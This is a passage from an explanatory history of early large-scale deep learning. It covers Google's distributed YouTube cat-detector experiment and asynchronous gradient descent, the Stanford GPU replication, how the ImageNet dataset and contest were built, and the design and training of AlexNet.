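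In model parallelism, each machine holds one part of the network. DistBelief divided the YouTube network by image region, so one machine might hold the filters for a patch near the left edge and another the filters for a patch in the middle. Because each filter covered only a small patch, machines had to exchange only the values near the borders between their regions. One copy of the network used 169 machines with 16 cores each, or 2,704 cores.

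Adding machines brought diminishing returns. Dean and colleagues timed several networks on different numbers of machines:

| Network | Machines | Speedup over one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 42 million weights, fully connected | 8 | 2.2 |
| Images, 1.7 billion weights, local patches | 81 | over 12 |

The speech network slowed down when it was split across more than eight machines, because each unit needed values from every unit in the layer below, and sending those values between machines took longer than the arithmetic. The image network kept getting faster as machines were added, but with 81 machines it ran only about 12 times as fast as with one. Much of the loss came from waiting for the slowest machine.

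### Five copies and outdated gradients

In data parallelism, several copies of a network learn from different examples at the same time. Le and colleagues divided the YouTube frames into five portions and gave each portion to its own copy. A parameter server, itself spread over many machines, held the official version of the weights. For the YouTube network it had 256 partitions, each responsible for about four million weights. Each copy repeated the following cycle:

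1. Fetch the current weights from the parameter server.
2. Compute the slopes of the loss (the gradient) on a batch of 100 images.
3. Send the slopes to the server, which immediately uses them to change the weights.

The copies did not wait for one another, so the method is called asynchronous stochastic gradient descent. Google called its version Downpour. The other copies had usually changed the weights on the server by the time one copy finished its batch, so that copy's slopes were slightly out of date when they arrived.

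A network with one weight, w, shows why this might be dangerous. Suppose the loss is ½w², which has slope w and is lowest at w = 0, and training starts from w = 1. The table compares five ordinary updates with the worst case for five copies, in which all of them read w = 1 before any has sent back an update.

| Learning rate | w after five updates in turn | w after five updates from the same old value |
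|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | −1.50 |

The outdated slopes do no harm at a rate of 0.1, but at 0.5 they leave the weight further from 0 than it started, and another round takes it to 2.25. In practice the effect is milder because copies send their slopes at different times, but it gets worse with more copies.

As precautions, Dean and colleagues began training with a single copy and added the others later, and they gave each weight its own learning rate by a method called Adagrad. The rate is γ/√(Σg²), where γ is a constant and the sum covers the squares of all the slopes g the weight has received so far. If a weight's slope was 1 on each of its first 100 updates, its rate is now γ/10. If the slope was 0.1 each time, the rate is γ. Weights with steep slopes, which are the most likely to overshoot, therefore take smaller steps. Dean and colleagues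 admitted there was little theory to show that any of this was safe for deep networks, but found that it worked remarkably well.

They accepted outdated slopes because otherwise all the copies would have had to wait for the slowest one at every step, and in a data centre some machine is always slow or out of order. *Scaling Deep Learning on GPU and Knights Landing clusters* (2017) gives slow networks between machines as another reason such systems were asynchronous.

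Dean and colleagues used the speech network as their main test of training speed. They trained it on 1.1 billion frames of sound and measured how long each method took to assign 16% of new frames to the correct one of 8,192 states. Downpour with Adagrad and 200 copies of the network was the fastest, taking less than a tenth of the time that a graphics card took. Another method, Sandblaster, which computed slopes over very large batches and took account of curvature, came second with 2,000 copies. Because the comparison set hundreds of copies against one card, it shows that a company with a large cluster could get results sooner, but not that the cluster used its hardware efficiently.

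Google later gave up most of this asynchrony. The chips it designed for neural networks had connections fast enough for all of them to take each step together. Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher interviewed alongside Dean in 2025, welcomed the change because it made experiments repeatable. Under the old system, results could depend on "whether there was a web crawler running on the same machine". *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog post about the system, describes its speed as long surpassed but the parameter server as still widely used. In 2015 Google released a successor, TensorFlow, as free software. According to *TensorFlow* (2016), earlier parameter-server systems had a fixed way of managing the shared weights, while TensorFlow let developers try their own.

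### How many computers?

Le and colleagues reported training on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores for three days. The five copies of the model ran on 169 machines each, which accounts for 845 machines and 13,520 cores. The other 155 machines presumably included the parameter server, but the researchers did not break down the total.

Other accounts differ. Le's slides for the talk *Tera-scale deep learning* list 2,000 machines and a week of training, and in 2025 Dean also remembered 2,000 computers. All three sources give 16,000 cores, so the difference in machines may only be whether each one had eight cores or sixteen. The difference in time matters more, because three days on 16,000 cores is about 1.2 million core-hours and a week is about 2.7 million. Any estimate of the computing power used in the experiment is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of two.

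### What single units had learned

To look for a unit that detected faces, Le and colleagues showed the trained network 37,000 labelled test images, of which 13,026 were faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the unit's output exceeded the threshold, and recorded the best accuracy. They repeated the test with human bodies and cat faces, which they chose because both are common on YouTube.

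| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit in the first layer after training | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best result from other unsupervised methods | 72.5% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Best unit, trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
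| Best unit, full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

A detector that labels every test image as having no face is right 64.8% of the time, because that share of the images contained no face, and makes 13,026 mistakes. The best face unit made about 6,800, roughly half as many. The cat unit reduced mistakes by only 28%.

The researchers chose the best unit and threshold using the same labelled images on which they reported its accuracy, which inflates the score. But the untrained network had the same advantage and gained only one or two percentage points from it, so most of the improvement came from training. The other unsupervised methods also had 1,000 machines for three days.

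In the most informative control, Le and colleagues used the standard face detector to remove every training frame that contained a face, then retrained the network. Its best face unit's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the best template's. The network had therefore learned its face detector from the faces in the videos, and a general sensitivity to round shapes or skin colours would not have been enough to reach 81.7%.

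The face unit also kept responding to faces when their position, size or viewing angle changed. The researchers tested this with ten face images, which they shifted and rescaled, and ten sequences of people turning their heads. Twenty examples are too few to establish how much change the unit could tolerate.

### A record on ImageNet, mostly from labels

To test whether features such as the face-responsive unit helped with a practical task, Le and colleagues tried the network on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They pretrained it without labels on images from ImageNet and YouTube, added a classifier for each category, and adjusted all the weights using the labels for half the collection. As a control, they trained the same network with labels from random starting weights, without pretraining. The table shows the share of the remaining images that each method classified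 correctly.

| Method | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, random start | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, pretrained | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Random guessing among 22,000 categories would be right less than 0.005% of the time. The pretrained network's 15.8% accuracy was 70% better than the previous record, and became the paper's best-known result after the cat detector. A network without any pretraining achieved two-thirds of that gain, 4.3 of 6.5 percentage points. On 10,000 categories, the improvement over the previous record was only 15%, which suggests that the earlier record on 22,000 was easier to beat.

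Pretraining improved accuracy by 16 to 19% over a random start in both tests. On 10,000 categories, it raised the network's accuracy from slightly below that of hand-engineered features to clearly above it. Speech researchers were finding at about the same time that pretraining hardly mattered with enough labels, but here it helped even with several million labelled photographs. The network used neither rectified units nor dropout, so the result doesn't show whether pretraining would have helped a network that used them.

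### What the newspapers left out

The *New York Times* reported the experiment on its business pages the week Le presented it at a conference in Edinburgh. Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?*, wrote that Google's "brain" had looked for cats in YouTube videos and taught itself to recognise them, and quoted Dean as saying that it "basically invented the concept of a cat".

The researchers did not tell the network during training which frames contained cats, but the network did not single out cats as a category by itself either. After training, the researchers used 10,000 labelled pictures of cats to search its many thousands of units for the one that responded to cats best. Markoff's article does not mention that even this unit was only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no". The researchers also produced the blurry picture of a cat that accompanied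 the story, by computing which image would make the unit respond most strongly.

Markoff also reported that the network had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier systems on a list of 20,000 objects, but he did not explain that this part of the work needed labels or that the network was still wrong 84% of the time. Shorter accounts were less accurate. Datamation's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* reported that the system had taught itself to recognise cats "and 19,999 other items" with surprising accuracy. Smithsonian Magazine's headline, *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*, gave the number of cores as the number of computers. Years later, *Brain*, a page on the website of the laboratory, X, described the training images as thumbnails of cats, although they were random frames.

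Google's announcement encouraged some of this. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) compared the network to a "newborn brain" watching YouTube for a week. They attributed the 70% improvement on ImageNet to the use of unlabelled data, although their team achieved most of it without such data in a control experiment. Ng was more careful with Markoff, calling the comparison between the network's weights and the brain's synapses "loose and frankly awful". Le and colleagues estimated that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network.

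Some readers in the field were impressed instead by the team's use of computing power. A Google employee outside the project argued in the blog post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* that for twenty years faster computers had made little difference to machine learning, because the leading methods could not make good use of them. The employee wrote that the team had now improved results substantially just by using more computing power, but noted that the system "still fails 85% of the time".

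By the time of the announcement, the project had moved from Google X to the division that ran the search engine, where its members were working on speech recognition and image search.

### Three machines instead of a thousand

Few universities could borrow 1,000 computers for three days. Within a year, Ng's Stanford group had repeated the experiment with much less equipment. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing), Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) used servers with four graphics cards each and four gigabytes of memory per card.

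The main difficulty was moving data between servers. A card holding 250 million weights (one gigabyte) could compute their slopes in milliseconds per image, but sending those slopes over an ordinary network cable would take at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues solved this in two ways. They connected the servers with InfiniBand, a type of supercomputer network that can carry up to 56 gigabits a second, which would cut the eight seconds to about 0.14. They also relied entirely on model parallelism, in which each card held the weights for one region of the image. All the cards worked on the same 96 images at once and exchanged only the outputs of units near the regions' borders. This produced the same result as a single enormous card would have, with no outdated slopes.

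A second problem was that filters with separate weights at every position run inefficiently on graphics cards, which had also slowed the Stanford network of 2009. The fast routines for matrix multiplication are designed for a full table of weights, and here most entries would be zero. The group's first program reached 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Coates and colleagues then changed the network slightly, so that blocks of 128 neighbouring units all took their input from the same patch. Each block could then be computed as an ordinary matrix product, and speed rose to between 700 and 885 billion operations a second.

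They trained two networks on 10 million YouTube thumbnails and tested them in nearly the same way as Google had:

| | Google, 2012 | Stanford, smaller | Stanford, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | up to 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | about 2 days | about 3 days |
| Best face unit | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
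| Best body unit | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Best cat unit | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Google's run took 3,000 machine-days and the smaller Stanford run about six. Neither group published prices. A server with four graphics cards and a fast network connection costs more than a plain one, but even at ten times the price per machine, the three Stanford servers would have cost 3% as much as Google's thousand. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented the system as a way for institutions with little money to join this kind of research.

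Graphics cards account for only part of the saving. The Stanford group trained the network one stage at a time, while Google had trained all three stages together. The Stanford group also used the same weights for encoding and decoding, which halved the number to store. Google already owned the machines it used, so it gave up only the other work they could have done during the three days of the experiment.

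Other laboratories soon adopted the approach. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) trained an unsupervised network with 15 billion weights on 99 million Flickr photographs. Training took eight days on 98 servers with graphics cards at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

The larger Stanford network, however, was worse than the smaller one at detecting faces, bodies and cats, despite having six times as many weights. Coates and colleagues had kept Google's design almost unchanged. Tuning the settings improved the larger network's scores slightly, but they thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms. When Markoff asked in 2012 whether running existing methods on a larger scale would be enough, Ng had replied that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

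## ImageNet, the labelled dataset and its contest, 2009–2011

Google's network owed most of its gain on ImageNet to labels from a project that Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton in 2007. Her experience with Caltech 101 had taught her that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. According to Understanding AI, she became preoccupied with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of objects, and wanted a dataset that covered all of them.

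### From a dictionary to labelled photographs

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. For example, a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and a dog is a mammal. Each set covers one meaning, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money are separate entries. WordNet has about 80,000 sets of nouns, and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 good photographs for most of them.

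The ImageNet team first sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand results per query, so the team also added words from the category above ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave over 10,000 candidates per category on average. Only about one search result in ten was correct, so this would yield roughly 1,000 usable pictures per category.

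Li had planned to pay Princeton undergraduates to pick these out, until she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take more than 18 years. They turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and finished in about two years. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

A worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and marked the ones that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and often disagreed, especially about narrow categories, so the number of votes had to vary:

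1. Ask at least ten workers about each picture in a small random sample from the category.
2. From the sample, work out how likely a picture is to be good after each combination of yes and no votes.
3. For every other picture in the category, keep collecting votes until the probability reaches a fixed threshold.

Deng and colleagues give these probabilities for two categories:

| Votes so far | Cat | Burmese cat |
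|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |

At a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough to accept a picture of a cat, but a picture of a Burmese cat would need more than three. Understanding AI reports that three people looked at each image, which may be an average or a simplification.

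### How large, and how accurate

When Deng and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009, it covered 12 branches of WordNet, such as mammals, vehicles and fruit. Mammals and birds made up almost half of the pictures. Two years later the dataset was about four times as large, according to the count Sánchez and Perronnin give in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*.

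| Dataset | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | about 9,000 | 101 |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 | 19,737 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 |
| ImageNet, 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 |
| ImageNet, 2011 | over 12 million | about 17,000 |

PASCAL VOC was the dataset used in the leading annual object recognition contest. ImageNet's pictures averaged about 400 by 350 pixels. TinyImages had more pictures, 80 million, but they were as small as CIFAR-10's. Nobody had checked them, and only an estimated 10 to 25% matched their category.

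To measure ImageNet's accuracy, Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check the pictures in 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy. On average, 99.7% of the pictures showed what their label said. The check covered only mammals and vehicles, which made up about a third of ImageNet's categories at the time.

### A contest with hidden answers

ImageNet attracted little notice at first. The 2009 conference put it in a poster session, and Li decided to build a contest around it. The first contest ran in 2010 as a side event to PASCAL VOC. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own history, describes how the organisers drew 1,000 categories at random and then removed the obscure ones. No category could contain another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both appear.

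Teams received 1.26 million labelled training images, between 668 and 3,047 per category, and another 50,000 for checking their progress. The organisers collected 150,000 new photographs for the test, 150 per category, and released them without labels. Each team sent back a text file with up to five guesses per photograph.

The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would be right about the picture but wrong by the label. With five guesses it could name both. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matches the label:

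error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of photographs and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for photograph i matches its label and 1 if it does not. Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%. The organisers also scored the first guess alone, and tried a measure that penalised mistaking a dog for a ship more than mistaking it for another breed. All three ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 they used only top-5 error.

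Over 150 people or groups registered for the 2010 contest, but only 11 teams submitted results. Berg, Li and Deng (2010) reported these figures at the closing workshop in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*.

### Trouble with labels and categories

Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test photographs from the 2012 contest by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of 0.3%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.8%. Even 0.8% was far too small to matter when the best programs failed on a quarter of the photographs.

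But this check, like the one in 2009, tested only whether the labelled object was in the picture. The picture of a strawberry with an apple beside it passes, although the label omits the apple. Scores based on a model's first guess were affected most, since a model that named the apple would be marked wrong. Allowing five guesses does not fully solve the problem for a picture of a cluttered kitchen. Voting filters out careless errors but not confusions that most voters share, and the checks could easily miss these. For example, someone who has just read about the shingle oak on Wikipedia may not be able to tell it from other oaks.

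The categories varied greatly in difficulty. The average error across the 2010 submissions was 12% for odometers and 14% for websites, but 92% for two kinds of tree, the logwood and the China tree. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that WordNet had idiosyncrasies. Because it was a dictionary, some of its entries correspond to almost nothing that can be photographed. About a fifth of ImageNet's categories in 2009 had very few pictures, either because the web had few or because the definition was hard to illustrate, as with "two-year-old horse".

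In 2011 the contest's organisers introduced a second task, in which programs had to draw a box around the object, and changed 321 of the 1,000 categories. They removed "New Zealand beach", for example, because it was unclear where the box should go. In 2012 they replaced another 90 categories with breeds of dog, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Error rates from different years therefore come from somewhat different tests.

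ImageNet's photographs were also easier than PASCAL's in one respect, because the labelled object filled more of the picture (36% on average, against 24%) and left less background for a program to ignore.

### The 2010 winner

A team from the electronics company NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers won in 2010. Its system, which Lin, Lv and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale Image Classification*, describe in detail, followed the usual design of hand-engineered features and a trained classifier:

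1. **Describe small patches.** Shrink the photograph to at most 500 pixels a side and cover it with overlapping patches 16, 24 and 32 pixels wide, several thousand in all. Summarise each patch by a histogram of the directions of its edges, which captures shape, and in some versions also by a code for its texture. These summaries are called local descriptors.
2. **Encode each descriptor.** Group descriptors from many images into clusters, and keep the centres of the clusters as a "codebook" of typical patches, with 8,192 entries in the smallest version. Find the 20 entries closest to a new descriptor and the mixture of them that best reproduces it. The new code consists of the 20 mixing weights, with zeros for all other entries.
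3. **Pool the codes.** Combine the codes of all patches in the same region of the photograph. With ten overlapping regions, this gives 10 × 8,192 = 81,920 numbers for the whole picture.
4. **Classify.** For each category, multiply each of these numbers by a weight and add up the results. The five categories with the highest totals are the five guesses.

The classifiers in the last step were linear support vector machines. For each picture, training reduces the loss

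max(0, 1 − ys),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here s is the total for the category, and y is 1 if the picture belongs to it and −1 if not. A picture of a geyser that scores 1.3 for "geyser" adds no loss. If it scores 0.4, it adds 0.6, and training raises the weights on whatever features the picture has.

Scale was the main difficulty. Computing the features on one machine would have taken 27 to 208 days, so Lin and colleagues used 20 machines. A standard program for training linear classifiers had produced nothing useful after two weeks, even on a simplified set of features. The team switched to stochastic gradient descent, the method that neural network researchers used, and averaged the weights during training. Five passes through the data were then enough. Training took about two days on two machines for the smaller sets of features and about a week on three machines for the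 larger ones.

The winning entry combined six versions of the system, which used different codebooks and two encoding methods. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010) reported in their contest slides, *ImageNet classification*, that the best single version reached about 65% top-5 accuracy and the combination 71.8%, an error of 28.2%. The team's first guess was wrong for 47% of the photographs.

Together, the six versions had about 1.2 billion classifier weights, slightly more than Google's later YouTube network. Training on the 1.26 million labels adjusted only these weights, which were in the last step. In a deep network, training would also have used classification errors to improve how the patches of each photograph were described.

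### The 2011 winner

The runner-up in 2010, Xerox's European research centre, won the following year with a similar system and a richer encoding called the Fisher vector. Sánchez, Perronnin and Mensink (2010) explain the basic design in their slides for the first contest, *Improved Fisher Vector for Large Scale Image Classification*. They reduced each edge or colour descriptor to 64 numbers and fitted a million descriptors with a mixture of 256 Gaussians, the kind of model that speech recognisers used.

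An older encoding simply counted how many patches fell into each cloud. The Fisher vector also records where in the cloud they fell. Suppose a descriptor is a single number and a cloud has its centre at 5 and a width of 1. Each of three photographs has two patches in this cloud:

| Patches | Count | Average offset from centre | Average squared offset, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
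| 6 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The photographs have identical counts but differ in the last two columns, whose values go into the Fisher vector, up to constant factors. With 64 numbers per descriptor, 256 clouds and eight regions of the image, the vector has 2 × 64 × 256 × 8 = 262,144 entries.

By 2011 the Xerox group was using vectors with up to 524,000 entries. At two megabytes each, the vectors for the contest's images would have filled 2.8 terabytes. To save space, Sánchez and Perronnin cut each vector into short pieces and replaced each piece with the number of the most similar one in a list of typical pieces. If a piece has eight entries and the list has 256 items, one byte replaces 32. They also skipped clouds that no patch had fallen into. Together, these methods shrank the vectors 64- to 128-fold with little loss of accuracy. The training program decompressed the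 vectors as it used them.

| Year | Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2010 | University of Tokyo | 44.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2011 | Amsterdam and Trento | 31.0% |
| 2011 | University of Tokyo | 36.0% |

Because the categories changed, comparing 28.2% with 25.8% is risky. But Sánchez and Perronnin also tested their method on the 2010 photographs and got 25.7% wrong, so the improvement was real. The error rate fell by about 2.5 percentage points in a year, a relative reduction of 9%.

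### Did vision need more data?

In 2007, a few months into the project, a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." By her account, many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures. Li has a stake in how the story is told, but the technical papers suggest that the doubters had good reasons.

Computing time was one obstacle. The winners of the PASCAL contests in 2007 and 2008 used nonlinear support vector machines, which compare pictures with one another. Lin and colleagues considered these far too slow for 1.2 million images, so a laboratory that moved to ImageNet had to give up its best classifier.

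Existing features also limited what a program could learn from more examples. Sánchez and Perronnin trained classifiers for 18 kinds of object on photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, varying the number of training images and the length of the Fisher vector. They scored the classifiers by average precision, where higher is better.

| Training images | 2,048 entries | 32,768 entries |
|---|---|---|
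| 1,800 | 35.1% | 39.9% |
| 45,000 | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| 926,000 | 44.5% | 55.7% |

Adding twenty times as many images to the first 45,000 gained only 0.6 points with the short vector but 5.3 points with the long one, which gave the system more capacity to use the extra data. A researcher who tested only compact features could reasonably have concluded that 45,000 images were enough.

It was also not obvious that people had to check every picture. In the 2010 PASCAL contest, the Xerox team raised its score from 61.2% to 68.3% by adding a million Flickr photographs, labelled only with the name of the Flickr group where users had posted them.

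The second ImageNet contest drew only four teams, and Li began to wonder whether the dataset was "too much for most algorithms to handle". A year later, a neural network cut the top-5 error to 16.4%.

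## AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

The network that cut the error to 16.4% came from the University of Toronto, where Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students of Geoffrey Hinton. The three entered the contest as the team SuperVision. The network later became known as AlexNet, after Krizhevsky.

Hinton told the museum that Sutskever had the idea of training a neural network on ImageNet and Krizhevsky made it work. According to Hsu, Sutskever expected neural networks to keep improving as they got more data, and ImageNet could supply it. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try. Krizhevsky was good at making programs run fast on graphics cards, and he had already written cuda-convnet, which trained convolutional networks on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. He extended it to run one network on several cards and trained the ImageNet version on a computer in his bedroom at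 his parents' house. Over the next year he kept adjusting the settings and retraining the network.

The team put cuda-convnet online in 2012, so other laboratories could use its fast convolution routines. The original AlexNet program was not released until March 2025. Hsu had asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020, but by then it belonged to Google, which had bought the team's company, and the negotiations took five years. Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) credits a team at Google led by David Bieber. The two sides also had to work out which of the program's many versions to release. Several programs called AlexNet on the code-sharing site GitHub are reconstructions from the published paper.

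### From pixels to 1,000 categories

That paper is *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented at the NIPS conference in December 2012 and republished in 2017 with a new prologue and epilogue. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It processes a photograph as follows:

1. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours. They move across the image four pixels at a time, and each produces a map of 55 by 55 outputs.
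2. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 block of a map. The blocks start two positions apart, so neighbouring blocks overlap, and each map shrinks to 27 by 27.
3. The second layer applies 256 filters to 5-by-5 patches of these maps. Another pooling step reduces the results to 13 by 13.
4. The third, fourth and fifth layers apply 384, 384 and 256 filters to 3-by-3 patches, with no pooling in between. A last pooling step leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers.
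5. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 rectified units combine these numbers, and a softmax layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

Each filter in the first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and a bias, so the 96 filters have 96 × 364 = 34,944 parameters. In the first fully connected layer, each of the 4,096 units has a bias and its own weight for each of the 9,216 inputs, which makes 4,096 × 9,217 = 37,752,832 parameters, over a thousand times as many.

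The same arithmetic gives these figures for the whole network:

| Layer | Size of each filter | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,944 | 105 million |
| Convolutional 2 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,456 | 224 million |
| Convolutional 3 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,120 | 150 million |
| Convolutional 4 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,936 | 112 million |
| Convolutional 5 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,624 | 75 million |
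| Fully connected 1 | – | 37,752,832 | 38 million |
| Fully connected 2 | – | 16,781,312 | 17 million |
| Softmax | – | 4,097,000 | 4 million |

The total is about 61 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as in LeNet-5. The three fully connected layers hold 96% of them. The convolutional layers hold only 4% but do more than 90% of the arithmetic, because they apply each filter at hundreds or thousands of positions. (In slides for the contest workshop, which have the same title as the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) put the number of connections at 630 million, somewhat below the 720 million or so that the table implies.)

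### One network on two cards

Krizhevsky used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards. Each had three gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the card used in the 2009 Stanford experiments, but the network he wanted was still too large for one card. The weights took up only about 240 megabytes, but training also required storing a gradient and a momentum value for every weight, and the outputs of about 650,000 units for all 128 images in a batch.

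He put half of each layer's filters on each card. If every filter had taken input from all the maps in the layer below, the cards would have spent much of their time exchanging data, so he limited the exchange to certain layers. Filters in the third layer took input from the maps on both cards, while those in the second, fourth and fifth layers used only the maps on their own card. This is why a second-layer filter in the table has a depth of 48, although the first layer produces 96 maps. The fully connected layers again took input from both cards.

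As an odd side effect of the division, the first-layer filters on one card learned to detect edges at various angles, mostly ignoring colour, while those on the other learned mostly coloured patterns and blobs. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

### Getting more out of 1.2 million photographs

Even 1.2 million labelled photographs were not many for a network with 60 million parameters. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels together supply about 12 million bits, or one for every five parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the network overfitted badly unless they took precautions.

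Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did little to prepare the photographs. They shrank each one until its shorter side was 256 pixels long, cut out the central square, and subtracted the average training image. AlexNet worked directly from the pixels, while earlier winners had relied on features designed by hand.

To enlarge the training set, the program cut a random 224-by-224 patch from each square and flipped half of the patches left to right. By the team's count, this gave 2,048 versions of every photograph. The versions are so similar that they help training far less than 2,048 separate photographs would, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

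The program also varied the colours. Krizhevsky and colleagues first found the three main directions, p₁, p₂ and p₃, in which the red, green and blue values of ImageNet's pixels vary, and the variance λ in each direction. Each time a photograph came up in training, the program added the same quantity to all its pixels:

α₁λ₁p₁ + α₂λ₂p₂ + α₃λ₃p₃.

The three α values are new random numbers each time, usually between −0.2 and 0.2. This resembles a change in the brightness or colour of the light, which should not change the object's label.

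Preparing the images did not slow training. While the graphics cards worked on one batch, the computer's main processor copied the next batch to the cards, altered the images in the one after that, and loaded a fourth from disk. The whole training set took up 27 gigabytes as JPEG files.

The third precaution was dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced that July. The team used it in the two fully connected hidden layers, which hold nearly 90% of the parameters. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

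### Five to six days of training

Krizhevsky trained all eight layers together, from random weights, by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For each batch, the program computed the average slope g of the loss and updated each weight w by the rule

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg, then w ← w + v.

The middle term, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly toward zero. Researchers normally used it to limit overfitting, but here it also lowered the error on the training images. The learning rate ε started at 0.01. Krizhevsky divided it by ten each time the error on a separate set of images stopped falling, three times in all.

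The starting weights were random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the largest layer, the rule Glorot and Bengio published in 2010 would have given 0.012. Many of the biases started at 1, as in the group's dropout experiments.

A full run made about 90 passes through the training images, or some 850,000 updates, and took five to six days ("about a week" in the workshop slides). The two cards together therefore processed 200 to 250 images a second.

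AlexNet, the best-known result from Hinton's group, did not use unsupervised pretraining, which Hinton had used in his belief nets six years earlier. The researchers wrote that they left it out to keep the experiments simple. They expected it to help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labeled data.

### What each part contributed

The paper lists the network's unusual features in order of importance, beginning with rectified linear units. To test them, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained two versions of a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, one with rectified units and one with tanh units, and chose the best learning rate for each. The rectified version reached a training error of 25% in a sixth of the time. The test measured how fast a network fits its training images, not how well it classifies new ones, and the speedup varied between networks. But training speed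 limited how many designs Krizhevsky could try. If tanh had slowed AlexNet by the same factor, one run would have taken about a month, allowing about a dozen runs a year.

Another feature, response normalisation, makes units compete. It divides a unit's output a by a number that grows with the outputs of its neighbours:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × Σa²)^0.75.

AlexNet's local response normalization reduces each unit's output according to the sum of the squared outputs of that unit and the units at the same position in four adjacent feature maps. An output of 50 falls to about 27 if the four neighbours are inactive, but to about 13 if one of them has an output of 200 and the other three are inactive.

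The table shows how much each choice lowered the first-guess and top-5 error rates, in percentage points.

| Choice | First guess | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | – |
| Two cards, compared with one card and half the convolutional filters | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test photograph | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
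| Colour changes | over 1 | – |
| Overlapping pooling blocks | 0.4 | 0.3 |

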